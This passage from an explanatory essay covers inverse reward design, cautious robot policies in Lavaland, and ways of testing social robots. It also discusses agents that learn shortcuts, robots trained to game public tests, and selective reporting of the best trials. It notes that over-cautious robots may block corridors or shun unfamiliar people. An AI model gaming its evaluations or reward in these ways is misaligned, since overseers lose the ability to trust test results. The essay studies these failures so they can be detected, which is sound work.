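The missing rug penalty is good evidence that rugs don't matter. If they did, a designer with β = 1 choosing between a reward with the penalty and one without it would have left it out only 0.03% of the time, because the robot would have behaved so badly in training without it. If rugs didn't matter, the designer would have left it out 88% of the time. Starting from even odds, the chance that rugs matter falls to about 1 in 2,600.

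Training included no wet floors, so a penalty relating to them would have made no difference. Its absence therefore isn't evidence about what the designer wanted, and the odds stay the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. The robot drives over the rug, because a 1-in-2,600 possibility will rarely be in the sample, but it goes round the wet floor. A robot that maximised its average score would be less careful. If it assigned a 10% probability to wet floors mattering, it would take the direct route, which would average 5 points.

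Asking the cleaner might be better still. With the same 10% chance, a robot that knew the answer would average 5.8 points, so asking beats both guessing and caution if it reduces the score by less than 0.8 points, which is slightly under one step of delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be essential but left them for later work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same inference with a designer who selects a reward from a set of options, and no longer requires the true reward to be a simple weighted sum. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the plausible rewards.

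The original experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer had considered grass, dirt and a target, but the robot then met lava, which the reward did not cover. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed its reward as written, even when it had no sensor for lava and had to work from raw measurements. Both did much worse when the reward depended on a program that first classified each square, partly because the program could easily mistake lava for the target. Rewards for polite conduct often come from a classifier too, so they may have the same problem.

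Caution causes social problems too. A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If no one in its training used a wheelchair, the robot may keep away from the first wheelchair user it meets, who would reasonably find it rude. The robot also needs a reference point for judging the worst case. If that is its starting position, it tends to stay put and block the corridor when it is very unsure.

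The central assumption of inverse reward design fails if the robot was already misbehaving in training. If the designer overlooked the greeting robot's endless greetings, the method would count them as evidence that the designer wanted them. The method also deals only with gaps in the reward, so it would not help a robot that had learned to follow ropes from a correct reward.

### Testing for the failures directly

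Each remedy misses some failures, so a designer also needs tests that could reveal them. Measuring average success is not enough, because a robot that has learned to follow the rope rather than the queue still succeeds in every pharmacy where the two coincide.

In the most useful new situations, the intended rule and a likely shortcut lead to different actions: a rope without a queue, a queue without a rope, or customers in chairs. Alcaraz built the six worlds this way, varying whether the agent had caused the exception, whether it had a route that broke no norm, and whether it had another goal that required the exception. What a test measures also depends on which part of the system is new to it. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the agents had trained on the ten test games but the classifiers had not, so the results show how well the classifiers transfer, not how an agent behaves in an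 unfamiliar setting.

The designer of a system that judges descriptions can describe the same act in many ways and check that the verdict stays the same. This would have caught the superhero agent that turned violent with one of three sets of phrasings. But a classifier that approves of everything would also pass, so the designer also needs pairs in which a small change in wording completely changes the manners, such as "he let her go first" and "she let him go first".

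Tests of a robot that moves among people need to include some who don't give way. The robot that collided in half of its runs among such people had looked almost faultless among people who reacted to it. A robot trained while invisible to pedestrians has already practised with people who don't give way, so it needs to be tested instead with people who slow down, step aside or wave it through.

The last kind of test measures harm that the reward leaves out. In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs that touched lava, which the written reward did not penalise. The supermarket simulator has twelve monitors that could be used in the same way, including ones for standing too close to another shopper, blocking the exit and leaving a cart unattended. Scheutz and Little used monitors both to penalise their demonstrators and to count breaches. A stricter design would use six for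 training and keep the other six for the test. If breaches fell on the first six but rose on the others, the robot would just have replaced one kind of rudeness with another.

Rare failures also take many runs to find. If a robot completes n independent trials without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The two-armed robot that yielded in all 43 of its conflicts with one person could therefore fail in up to about 7% of similar conflicts. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take around 300 trials without a failure.

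### When the test becomes the target

A public test is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because companies will train their robots to pass it and it will become another proxy for polite conduct. This has already happened on a small scale with EvoNav, whose robots reached their goals more often but got in people's way more.

A company that publishes only the best of several trials can make its method look far more reliable than it is, even if nobody means to cheat. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents from images to obey the "hungry" norm, the agents broke it in 14% of games and won 65% on average, but the best trial broke it in 7% and won 86%. For their main results, Neufeld and colleagues guarded against this problem by training 20 new agents with the chosen fines instead of reporting the best scores from the search for those fines.

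Examiners can meet this objection by publishing the standard but not the situations they will test. Everyone can know that the robot must not jump a queue, while the examiners invent new shops, phrasings and pedestrians each time. If the situations vary enough, training for the test is much the same as training for good manners. The examiners can also interview the people the robot met, which makes it harder for the robot to pass by exploiting a sensor flaw.

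I find no experiment among social robots that has tried this, so the reply rests on reasoning rather than results.

Secrecy also becomes less effective with each attempt. A company allowed to submit a robot fifty times can learn a lot from the scores, so the examiners have to limit attempts or replace the situations after each one.
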